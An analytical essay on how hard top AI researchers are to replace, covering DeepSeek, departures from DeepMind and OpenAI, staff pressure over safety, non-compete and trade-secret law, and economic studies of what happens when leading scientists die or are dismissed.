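Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May 2026 that his staff were "very ordinary people", no better than those at other companies, according to extracts from a leaked transcript in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the transcript was genuine. Liang argued that American researchers were ahead mainly because they had more compute. Chinese researchers have fewer chips, so they run fewer experiments and learn less, according to the summary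 of his reasoning in 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026). If he is right, some of what looks like rare talent is experience that new researchers can gain at a lab with enough chips.

Yet Liang told the same meeting that keeping his team stable was the one interest he could not compromise on, and perhaps his greatest risk. 万 (2026), in *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂*, quotes him as sure that DeepSeek would succeed if the team stayed together. His two remarks are compatible if the value lies mainly in the team as a whole. Each member might be ordinary, in that another lab could find someone as good, but the group has spent years learning how its own models, software and chips behave. A newcomer would quickly replace a departing member's skill but not that shared experience.

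DeepSeek had already lost some important people. TechNode (2026) reported that ten of the nearly 300 contributors to DeepSeek's V4 report in April 2026 were marked as having left, and that at least five core researchers had gone since the second half of 2025. They included Guo Daya, a main author of the R1 paper, who joined ByteDance. Ten out of 300 is a low rate of loss, but according to GMT8 Press' *China’s DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise*, an unconfirmed report, the departures helped persuade Liang to accept outside investment, and he insisted on a condition against poaching. He told investors that the share options staff received after the funding round had greatly reduced the risk, though he had reason to sound confident because he was asking them for money at the time.

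### Pay, freedom, colleagues and mission

Researchers' public explanations for changing jobs are rarely neutral. New recruits tend to praise their employer, and few people say publicly that they left for the money. Anonymous interviews are somewhat more reliable, though reporters choose whom to interview.

Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues were leaving for cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and for shares in OpenAI and Anthropic that might rise a great deal once the companies were listed. They also described low morale and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. A raise would not fix that frustration, because researchers also want to be at a lab that is winning.

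Some also disliked what their jobs had become. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and would hold back some work on generative AI for six months. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said more people began to leave around then.

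DeepMind's publication rules probably did not cause much of this, because 39% of the people who left went to OpenAI or Anthropic, which also keep the methods behind their best models secret. Researchers who mainly wanted to publish would have done better at a university. The rules may matter more because they removed a benefit that DeepMind could once offer instead of money. DeepSeek still offers that benefit. According to 机构调研记's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), Liang says that releasing its models openly gives employees a sense of achievement and holds the company together.

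Freedom at work can also attract people. Liang said that assigned projects should take up no more than half of employees' time, and that they could spend the rest on their own ideas. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at the Chinese technology company Tencent in 2025, said he chose it because it had good problems and products and ran on trust instead of performance figures. Tencent also gave him great authority, including over hiring top people at high salaries, and within a year he was running all its work on foundation models. Few researchers could demand such terms, and his statement is not enough to establish whether he would have gone for the trust alone.

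Researchers also sometimes leave a lab to follow colleagues. Several of the best-known scientists who left Google in 2026 took co-workers with them, or co-workers followed soon afterwards. Hurd said that people who left to start companies were "bringing some of their friends with them". Colleagues who leave together may just be reacting to the same problems, but later moves to a particular person's new lab are better evidence that some researchers attract others.

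Compute is harder to separate from the other reasons, because the labs with the most chips usually also pay well and have famous staff. It matters to researchers partly because it determines what they can learn. If Liang is right, someone who spends three years at a lab with few chips may fall behind an equally able person elsewhere.

Researchers often cite a lab's mission as a reason for joining. Wojciech Zaremba joined OpenAI in 2015 for a fraction of what Facebook had offered, and Liang said that DeepSeek's first few dozen employees would not have come if they had been thinking about money. The pay that researchers gave up is better evidence of their motives than the reasons they state. Liang's claim is weak evidence because he gave no figures for what his employees could have earned elsewhere.

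Jan Leike gave safety as his reason for leaving OpenAI. He had worked on AI safety at DeepMind before joining OpenAI in 2021, and from June 2023 he and Sutskever led its "superalignment" project, which sought ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had gradually lost trust in the company's leaders. Later that month he joined Anthropic.

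Leike's actions fit his explanation fairly well. He had worked on the same problem for years, gave up one of the most senior safety jobs in the industry, and went to a company whose founders had also left OpenAI. He also criticised OpenAI in public, which someone leaving for a better salary would not need to do. But Anthropic was growing fast and could offer him valuable shares, and the terms it gave him are not public. He did not have to choose between his principles and a high income, so the move is weak evidence of what he would have sacrificed for safety.

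### The threat to leave for Microsoft in 2023

An employee who is hard to replace can ask for more than money. If a researcher leaves, the lab loses whatever that person adds beyond the next-best candidate, while the researcher can probably start at a rival within weeks. The lab therefore has reason to give way on what the researcher cares about, as long as doing so harms it less than the departure would. When many people threaten to leave together, even those who would be easy to replace individually gain bargaining power, because no lab can hire hundreds of experienced people at once.

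OpenAI's staff did this in November 2023. On Friday 17 November the board of its non-profit parent removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, then offered the two men a new AI research group to run and was willing to hire the rest of the staff. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman and Brockman back. Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, also signed. Altman returned within days, and most of the board members who had dismissed him left.

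The threat was believable because Microsoft had the chips and broad rights to use OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have resumed much of their work there. Signing was also fairly safe once hundreds of others had done so. In 2015 Brockman had needed a trip to Napa to show nervous recruits that others were joining, and the letter similarly showed people thinking of leaving that others were prepared to leave too.

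The letter shows that OpenAI could not survive losing nearly all its staff, which would be true of almost any company, but not how hard any one signatory would have been to replace. It also does not show that the signatories acted only out of loyalty or concern for the mission. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and few investors would have paid that for a lab without its staff. The employees also overruled the board, which was meant to supervise the company and had a formal duty to put the non-profit's mission ahead of profit. That is a difficulty for people who hope that researchers will make companies behave more safely.

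### Pressure over safety in 2026

In 2026, some staff at AI companies used their influence to argue for caution. In July, senior employees of large AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). More than 1,000 people, including 394 OpenAI employees, supported a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. Several Anthropic employees endorsed his concerns.

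*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, Axios, 2 October 2026) described what the researchers had achieved. Brockman had cancelled plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI-industry political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI had recently supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Employees said they had helped turn the company away from resisting regulation. Curi wrote that the shortage of top researchers, and the resulting pay, had given them "enormous leverage". An OpenAI investor told Axios that the heads of AI companies must take safety seriously and accept regulation if they want to keep their best people.

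An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying that the company welcomed internal debate but based its policies on what it saw in its own technology and how quickly that was advancing. Other sources told Curi that executives were responding to public hostility towards AI and now regarded some regulation as inevitable. All three causes pushed OpenAI in the same direction in 2026, so nobody can say how much the researchers affected its policies. The cancelled donation is the best evidence of the researchers' influence, since staff had objected to that particular group.

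The day before Curi's article appeared, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press. They said they had dealt with outside safety groups as their jobs required, while the company was still working out its rules, and that Wang had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. They warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, because conduct that had seemed normal a month earlier could get them fired. The two sides disagree about the facts, and both have reputations to protect. Whatever the reason, the dismissals showed other employees that the company was willing to lose people who knew its safety problems well.

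By late November the disagreement had moved from politics to the safety of the models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company said it had acted in response to its staff.

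Supporters of this kind of pressure can point out that employees see dangers before regulators or journalists do, and that a company cannot easily dismiss their warnings as uninformed. The company also needs these employees to build its next model, so they can set it back by leaving, which most outside critics cannot do.

But researchers also own shares, which could lose much of their value in a long pause, and those who resign in protest usually lose any that have not yet vested. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, made a similar point about their superiors in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026), complaining that weak regulation had left decisions about releasing models to chief executives with "enormous financial conflicts of interest". Owning shares makes protest more expensive for the people with the most influence, though Coxon and the petition's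 signatories showed that it does not prevent people from speaking out.

Rivalry between labs further weakens the threat to leave. In 2023 OpenAI's staff could get what they wanted by moving to Microsoft or threatening to. A researcher who wants the whole industry to slow down has no such employer to turn to. Moving to another frontier lab would strengthen a competitor and might give the old employer a reason to hurry. Leaving the industry would hurt the lab only until it found a replacement, who would probably be less worried about the risks.

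## Contracts, trade secrets and competition law

A researcher's threat to leave gives them the most bargaining power if they can start work at a rival soon. They nearly always can in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. In Britain, Google DeepMind can stop some of its staff from joining rivals for months. In both places, researchers who leave are allowed to take their skills but not their employer's secrets, and the two are hard to tell apart in AI research.

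### Non-compete clauses

California law has made most non-compete clauses void since 1872. A researcher can resign from OpenAI and join Anthropic immediately, even if their contract forbids working for a rival. This helps explain why Californian labs rely on vesting shares, and on bonuses that staff lose by leaving early, to retain people.

British courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, and lasts no longer than that interest requires. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind used six-month clauses for some people working on Gemini and year-long ones for some senior researchers, and paid them during that time. Shortly before the report, Nando de Freitas, who had left DeepMind for Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair over their notice periods and non-competes. He worked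 for a competitor, so he had an interest in making DeepMind look like a bad employer. Google said it used the clauses selectively.

Having to wait for a recruit reduces what a rival should bid, especially if the rival mainly wants current know-how. Suppose a recruit's general skill is worth $10 million to a lab and their knowledge of the latest methods is worth another $10 million today. If the skill keeps its value but the knowledge loses half its value every six months as others catch up, the knowledge is worth $2.5 million after a year, and the most the lab should bid falls from $20 million to $12.5 million. If bids for DeepMind's London staff are much lower than bids for equally good researchers in California, companies are probably paying largely for knowledge that will soon be out of date.

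The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, tried to ban non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a Texas court struck down the rule before it took effect. The agency dropped its appeals in September 2025, according to Reed Smith's *From Rulemaking to Enforcement*, and removed the rule from the federal code on 12 February 2026 (FTC, *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule*, 2026).

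The FTC now judges non-compete clauses case by case. Its chairman, Ferguson (2026), explained in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that a non-compete is unlawful if its harm to competition outweighs any benefits that the employer could not get in a much less restrictive way. He was writing about Rollins, a pest-control company that had imposed two-year non-competes on nearly all its workers. The FTC made Rollins stop enforcing them against more than 18,000 people. Ferguson noted that the company's methods were available online and that its technicians did not need secret information to do their jobs.

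An AI researcher is in almost the opposite position, so a lab could defend a non-compete more easily than Rollins could. The FTC's order also exempted senior leaders who both set company policy and are eligible for shares. Most AI researchers have shares but do not set policy, so the exemption would not automatically cover them.

State law will probably matter more to the labs. Washington, the home of Microsoft and Amazon, will void all non-competes on 30 June 2027, including existing ones. Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026) lists California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma as the other states with bans. The Washington law also covers agreements that make people repay or give up money if they compete, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington State Dramatically Expands Noncompete Ban* (2026). Without that provision, a company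 could replace a non-compete with a large bonus that only those who join rivals have to repay. Ordinary vesting is different because people lose their unvested shares even if they leave to retire.

### The agreements between Apple, Google and others

Employers can also restrict movement by agreeing not to approach each other's employees. Several technology companies made such agreements in pairs from about 2005 to 2009. In 2007 a Google recruiter contacted an Apple engineer. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, complained to Eric Schmidt, his counterpart at Google, and Google dismissed the recruiter.

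In September 2010 the US Department of Justice sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to recruit each other's employees, and settled with them the same day. The companies paid no fine but promised not to make such agreements for five years. A class action on behalf of about 64,000 technical employees followed. In 2014 Judge Lucy Koh rejected a $324.5 million settlement with Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe as too small, and in 2015 she approved one of $415 million, or about $6,500 a worker before legal fees. The workers' economist had estimated their lost pay at around $3 billion.

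A no-poach agreement lowers pay by removing a bidder. If Lab 2 in the earlier auction had promised not to recruit from Lab 1, researcher A's premium would have fallen from just over $40 million to almost nothing, even though A's value to each lab would have been the same. People who never intended to move also lose, because they hear from fewer recruiters. Recruiters tell them what they could earn elsewhere, and they and their colleagues can use that figure to ask for a raise.

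*Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley*, a 2021 paper by the economist Matthew Gibson, estimates that the agreements reduced salaries by 5.6% and also reduced stock bonuses. Gibson used salaries that workers reported to the website Glassdoor. He compared pay at the companies in the agreements with pay at similar companies, before and after the government's investigation ended the agreements. The 5.6% figure is an average across many kinds of job. The loss may have been larger for people with rare skills, since only a few companies would have bid for them even without the agreements.

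These agreements had ended by the time Google bought DNNresearch in 2012 and tried to keep Ilya Sutskever in 2015. If the largest companies had still been avoiding hiring from each other, Wojciech Zaremba and his colleagues might have had far fewer offers.

Some no-poach agreements are legal. Ferguson's statement cites a 2021 appeals-court decision that allowed one between two healthcare staffing agencies because they needed it to work together without losing staff to each other. An American court might also allow the anti-poaching condition that DeepSeek reportedly demanded from its investors, since investors learn a great deal about the companies they fund. This reasoning would not justify an agreement between two rival labs that weren't working together.

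### Skill and secrets

Under the main federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company must show that its information is valuable because it is secret and that the company took reasonable steps to keep it secret. It must also show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the information improperly. Skill that a person would gain in any similar job is not a trade secret, even if they learned it entirely on paid time. A researcher may not use a trade secret at a rival, even if they only memorised it and never copied a file.

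| What the researcher takes | Usual legal position in California |
|---|---|
| Skill at working out why a training run is failing | Free to use |
| A method the old employer has published | Free to use, unless a patent covers it |
| Memory of which unpublished ideas the team tried without success | Often disputed; specific results can be trade secrets |
| The exact mix of training data for an unreleased model | A trade secret if the lab protected it |
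| Copied source code | A trade secret if the lab protected it, and the easiest kind of taking to prove |

Tacit knowledge mostly falls into the first and third rows. Years of failed experiments improve a researcher's judgement, which they cannot leave behind when they change employers.

Courts in many American states accept the argument, known as inevitable disclosure, that someone in a sufficiently similar new job is bound to use the old employer's secrets. California's courts have rejected it since a 2002 case about a lock company, because it would turn any confidentiality agreement into a non-compete, as the lawyer Sarah Tishler explains in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*.

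### xAI against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

Elon Musk's xAI tested these rules in 2025 when it sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. OpenAI had offered Li a job in late July, and he accepted within days. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) describes xAI's complaint, which alleged that he had sold about $7 million of xAI stock and resigned three days later. xAI accused him of copying its entire code base to a personal cloud account, and said he had admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he took secrets and tried to hide it. The FBI searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued.

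On 2 September Judge Rita Lin barred Li from any generative AI work at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of all its confidential information in his possession. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) also forbade him to discuss generative AI with anyone at those companies. OpenAI withdrew its offer. xAI could thus temporarily keep an engineer in California from working for its rivals, much as a British non-compete would have. But it needed evidence about particular files, and an employee who had the same knowledge but had taken no files could have left freely.

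xAI's separate suit against OpenAI, filed that September, failed. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI in quick succession that summer, nearly all for OpenAI. According to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026), another engineer allegedly copied files that included a recording of Musk discussing the company's plans. Two people admitted keeping work chats, and one tried without success to open an xAI document about data centres after starting at OpenAI. Two others were not accused of taking anything. Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former staff did, but "notably absent" was anything about the conduct of OpenAI itself.

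xAI tried again in March, pointing to the questions that OpenAI had asked Li and to a presentation he gave while it was recruiting him. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case for good, saying that it would be "futile" to continue, The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reported. She found no adequate claim that Li had disclosed secrets in the presentation or that OpenAI had encouraged him to take any. Employers routinely ask candidates about past projects, and she did not want to make them liable for it, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains.

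xAI's early success against Li had also weakened its case against OpenAI. Because he never started work there, xAI could hardly argue that OpenAI had used what he took.

Even with a stronger complaint, xAI would have struggled to prove use of its trade secrets. Tishler compares the case with one from 2019, in which WeRide, a self-driving car company, sued a start-up founded by its former chief executive. The start-up had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after another former WeRide employee left, and an expert said nobody could have developed it independently in that time. Its cars also carried their radar in the same unusual place as WeRide's. The court found this evidence sufficient for a preliminary injunction. Similar evidence would be harder to find against an AI lab, because labs release better models every few months and outsiders can't see a training method as they could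 see the radar.

### Hiring people for "recipes"

Chinese companies are often frank about hiring rivals' researchers for what they know. Staff and recruiters told 智能涌现 in 2026 that the companies are buying training "recipes", which include the size of the model, the proportions of different kinds of data, the order of the training stages and the tricks that make them work. One full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan in compute, and sometimes more than 100 million (about $15 million), so a recruit who can prevent one failed experiment may be worth a salary of 10 million yuan.

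One recruiter said that only about 200 people in China could lead the first, largest stage of training a big model. ByteDance's list of key researchers to approach in 2024 had a few hundred names. Few people can get experience leading this work because few companies have enough chips, and only a handful of employees at those companies run the largest training jobs.

智能涌现 gives two examples of recipes apparently moving with people. Zhou Chang, who had led work at Alibaba on models that handle images as well as text, joined ByteDance in the second half of 2024. The article credits him with rapid progress that became the basis of Seedance, ByteDance's successful video model. Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5 model, moved to Moonshot AI, whose K3 report lists him as an author. An industry insider said he had mainly worked on training the model to write software on its own, which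 was Zhipu's strength.

Neither case shows how much the recruit contributed. ByteDance had plenty of chips and many other good researchers, and it might have improved its models without Zhou. Both examples also come from companies that succeeded after hiring an expert, and those that made no progress after doing so rarely attract such articles. The cases don't show that either man took anything he wasn't entitled to, since experience in a kind of training is general skill.

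According to the same article, technical details leak most often in job interviews, because candidates explain how their current team works to impress the next one. Lin's ruling would not protect a company that demanded secrets as a condition of employment, but a lab is hard to sue if it asks ordinary questions and candidates reveal too much, particularly if it never receives a document.

If much of what companies pay researchers is for the recipes they know, individual researchers are easier to replace than their salaries suggest, because the second person to bring a recipe is worth much less than the first. Companies that hire researchers for a recipe are also paying partly for information they may not be allowed to use.

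### Merger review of licence-and-hire deals

When a company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its researchers, the deal can affect competition as much as buying the whole start-up would. However, no merger authority can order a researcher to stay at a start-up.

In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection earlier that year was a merger, because the team, its know-how and the rights to the technology together made up enough of a business. The authority still approved the deal at the first stage, because Inflection's chatbot had few British users and was not a strong competitor. Germany's competition office also considered it a merger, but said it could not review the deal because Inflection had done too little business in Germany. The European Commission dropped its inquiry after a court ruling limited its power to take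 such cases from member states.

American companies have to notify the government before large purchases of voting shares or assets. Hiring employees does not count, and a non-exclusive licence or a nonvoting stake, such as Meta's in Scale AI, usually doesn't either. The authorities can still challenge deals that don't have to be reported. The FTC began looking into Microsoft and Inflection in 2024, and in 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Department of Justice was examining Google's agreement with Character.AI. Neither inquiry had led to a lawsuit by early 2026. In January 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency would look at whether companies were using such deals to avoid merger review.

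Stricter review of such deals might have less effect on where researchers work than on who gets paid. Without the Character.AI deal, Google could still have offered Noam Shazeer a job and he could have accepted, but the start-up's investors and remaining staff would then have received much less. However, review could stop a company from paying a large licence fee to make a founder's departure acceptable to everyone with a vote, which would make it harder to remove a competitor by hiring its leaders.

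### What non-competes do to mobility and invention

Michigan provides one of the best tests of non-competes because its legislature began to allow them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it replaced an old competition law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, a 2009 paper by Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming, used patent records to compare inventors in Michigan with those in states that still did not enforce the clauses. It found that Michigan inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in the other states. The drop was larger among inventors who specialised in a narrow technical field, as many AI researchers do.

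Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015. *Locked In?*, a 2022 paper by Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues, found that mobility then rose by 11% and the pay of newly hired workers by 4%. Top AI researchers might gain more from such a ban because more companies compete for them, or less because they can already negotiate better contracts than most technology workers.

The broadest evidence on innovation comes from *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, a 2023 paper by Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei. It covers every change in state non-compete law from 1991 to 2014, comparing states that changed their rules with states that did not. Patents fell by 16% to 19% over the ten years after an average-sized move towards stricter enforcement. Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation in AI, where labs publish many advances and keep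 others secret. Still, if non-competes mainly encouraged companies to do more research, patents should have risen.

Jessica Jeffers found some support for enforcing non-competes in *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (2024). Using career histories from LinkedIn, she found that where enforcement became stricter, fewer employees left and fewer new companies were founded, but established companies in knowledge-intensive industries invested more. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and a long non-compete might have delayed or prevented their company. It would also have given OpenAI more reason to train staff and share its plans with them.

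Ferguson makes that case for protection in his statement. An employer that can lose people at any moment may spend less on training them and tell each of them less, so colleagues learn less from one another. The argument is stronger in AI than in pest control, because frontier labs have valuable secrets and would find it hard to prove in court that a rival had used them. If a lab cannot detect leaks, it may reasonably want to delay a departing employee's move to a rival.

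But California's labs have made some of the largest research investments in history without non-competes. They evidently expect to profit even though their staff can leave for rivals, perhaps because a rival needs chips as well as know-how, and because a lead of a few months can bring in a lot of revenue. Free movement also gives researchers influence over more than their pay. The OpenAI employees' threat to move to Microsoft in 2023 would have been much less convincing if they had needed to wait a year before starting there.

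If a government allows non-competes for researchers, making employers pay full salaries during the wait would limit their use. Labs would want to reserve the clause for people who know something a rival could use. If the year is unpaid, a company has little reason not to impose it on everyone, as Rollins showed with its technicians.

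## What happens to a field when a leading scientist dies or leaves

Some researchers leave a lab because a project is going badly, and others because a success has brought them better offers, so the lab's later results partly reflect things that began before they left. A sudden death is a better test of how much other people's research depended on a scientist, because its timing has nothing to do with how the work was going. Much the same is true when a government dismisses scientists for their ancestry. Economists have used both kinds of event to measure this dependence.

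The economists also need a comparison group, because researchers' output rises and falls over a career anyway. Suppose that a dead scientist's co-authors published 100 papers a year between them before the death and 90 a year afterwards. If similar researchers who had not lost a co-author went from 100 to 95 over the same years, the death explains only about half of the drop. The comparison works if the two groups' output would have followed the same path without the death, so the economists check that it did in the years before.

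### The co-authors of dead stars

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008; journal version 2010) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003. All were 67 or younger and still doing research. They ranked in roughly the top 5% of their profession, judged by funding, citations, patents and prizes. They had written papers with 5,267 medical school faculty members, or about 47 each. The study matched nearly every one of these co-authors with a similar scientist who had worked with an eminent scientist who did not die.

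After a star's death, the co-authors' output, weighted toward papers in frequently cited journals, fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group. When Azoulay and colleagues left out papers written with the star, the fall was about 5%. It took three or four years to become clear, and the co-authors' output never recovered. A 5% loss across 47 people equals the output of more than two of them, and the papers the star would have written are lost as well.

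Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors did worse after the star's death because they had lost a source of ideas that they could not replace. The fall was steeper among people who worked on topics close to the star's, and among co-authors of the most cited stars. Interrupted projects probably don't explain it, because the people who had worked with the star most often or most recently did not do significantly worse than the others, and on average a pair had published its last joint paper nine years before the death. The loss of favours from the star is also an unlikely explanation, because co-authors lost no more if the star had sat on the committees that award government research grants.

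The co-authors kept more than 90% of their output, but many of them ran their own laboratories. The study did not cover students and junior staff, who might have suffered more.

### The partners of ordinary inventors

Colleagues can suffer a lasting loss even when the person who died was not exceptional. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Jaravel, Petkova and Bell used American tax and patent records to study the deaths of 4,714 inventors aged 60 or younger. Most were not stars, and on average they had applied for two or three patents in their lives.

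For each inventor who had died, Jaravel and colleagues found a living inventor who was born in the same year and had applied for the same number of patents, then followed the co-inventors of both. Eight years after the death, the dead inventors' co-inventors were earning about $7,000 (4%) a year less than they otherwise would have. Their number of patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, was down 15%.

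Jaravel and colleagues looked separately at other inventors at the same firm and at people who had worked only with the dead inventor's partners, and found that neither disruption at the firm nor wider effects on the inventor's network explained the damage. It was greatest in pairs that had worked together a lot, and most of it came from patents the two could no longer produce together. The value of a partnership also seemed to grow with each joint project, which suggests that the partners had learned to work with each other and were not just well matched from the start. This supports Liang Wenfeng's view that DeepSeek's success depended on keeping its team together.

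If much of the value is in the partnership, people should do better when they move together. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye studied American inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Those who depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents afterwards. But former collaborators often moved to the same new firm, and those who did became more productive. This is a reason for a company to hire a whole group, as Google did with Character.AI, even if it mainly wants one person. A star who brings colleagues along may also look more productive than the same star would alone.

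### Outsiders enter the field

Losing a scientist can hurt their collaborators without hurting the field. In *When 'superstar' scientists die* (2008), an MIT announcement of their findings, the economists suggested that when one group of researchers shrinks after a star's death, another might slowly grow to take its place. They mentioned the physicist Max Planck's remark, usually paraphrased as "science advances one funeral at a time".

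Two of the three researchers tested the idea a decade later with another colleague in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019). The paper covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. About two in five of the deaths were sudden, and the main results were similar for sudden and expected deaths.

To define a star's field, Azoulay and colleagues took each paper the star had published as senior author in the last five years of life, and used software to find other papers on the same subject. For example, the biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, had published a paper in 1998 on how yeast forms spores. The software found 72 related papers, which they treated as one small field. They compared it with fields built in the same way around papers by living stars, such as one on hepatitis C published in the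 same journal in 1998. In all, they compared 3,076 fields that had lost a star with 31,142 that had not.

After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total still rose by about 5%, though that estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no real change.

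The new papers were unusually good. The number of papers by non-collaborators that later ranked in the most cited 1% rose by 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter did not increase. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the field before, rather than from the star's established competitors. These newcomers worked on the field's central questions but drew on newer research from outside it and cited the star less.

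Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed out of these fields because they did not want to challenge a famous expert. The stars apparently had not excluded them deliberately. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on government grant committees, and another three edited journals. After a star's death, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% in the fields of the more highly cited stars and by less than 4% in the others. The rise also seemed smaller where the star's friends had influence over grants, though the evidence for this is weaker.

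The counts leave out the star's own papers, so a field could gain 5% on this measure and still have lost its best work. The newcomers also came from other fields, where they might have done equally useful work. The result therefore doesn't show that science is better off without its stars, but it does show that a leading scientist can be very hard for close colleagues to replace while the field as a whole continues to do well. By analogy, losing a top AI researcher would probably matter more to the lab that employs them than to a government concerned with the progress of AI in general.

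### German scientists and German buildings

In April 1933, within months of taking power, the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university staff. More than 1,000 academics lost their posts. Göttingen, then one of the world's great centres of mathematics, lost over half of its mathematicians, while some other departments lost nobody. The economist Fabian Waldinger used these differences to study what happened to the people and departments left behind.

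A version of Waldinger's 2012 study, *Peer Effects in Science*, followed physics, chemistry and mathematics professors who kept their jobs, using data from 1925 to 1938. It found no drop in publications among those whose departments lost colleagues, even outstanding ones, as would be expected if good colleagues make each other more productive. Losing a co-author did reduce a researcher's output, wherever the co-author worked. According to Jaravel and colleagues, Waldinger found that losing a co-author of average quality reduced publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Doctoral students also suffered when their department lost good professors, probably because they did not yet know many people elsewhere.

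Having a brilliant colleague nearby seems to have mattered little to an established scientist unless the two wrote papers together. But Waldinger's data stop five years after the dismissals, and the American co-authors' losses took three or four years to become clear, so he could have missed a slow decline.

Waldinger's later study, *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016), bears most directly on whether people or equipment matter more. It compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of German cities in the Second World War, which destroyed some departments' facilities and left others intact. Bombers at the time could barely hit a chosen district, let alone a particular department, so the damage to a university had little to do with the quality of its research.

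| Loss to a department | Fall in research output soon afterwards | Long-term effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of its scientists | 0.2 standard deviations | The loss persisted |
| 10% of its facilities | 0.05 standard deviations | The department recovered |

A standard deviation measures how much output varies between departments. If output followed a bell curve, a department in the middle would drop to about the 42nd percentile after losing a tenth of its scientists, and to about the 48th after losing a tenth of its facilities. The effect of the dismissals was still visible in 1980, almost half a century later.

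Losing star scientists did much more damage than losing others, which Waldinger attributes to their importance in attracting other successful scientists. This fits with his earlier finding that the professors who stayed were no less productive as individuals. But a department without its stars had trouble recruiting equally good people, and each weak appointment made the next good one harder. Of the three things people may mean by "hard to replace", the experience of these departments best supports the power to attract others.

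*German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, a 2014 paper by Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger, compared the research fields of chemists who had fled Germany for the United States with those of other German chemists. After the refugees arrived, patents by American inventors rose by 31% in their fields. Most of the increase came from new people entering those fields rather than from existing inventors becoming more productive.

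The four-to-one ratio may not hold in other settings. The dismissed scientists were better than average, so a department that lost 10% of its staff lost more than 10% of its ability. The sample also included mathematicians, who need little equipment. Anyone with enough money could rebuild a laboratory after the war, but few foreign scientists had wanted to move to Nazi Germany, and few of the refugees came back. A department that could hire freely from the whole world would probably have recovered sooner.

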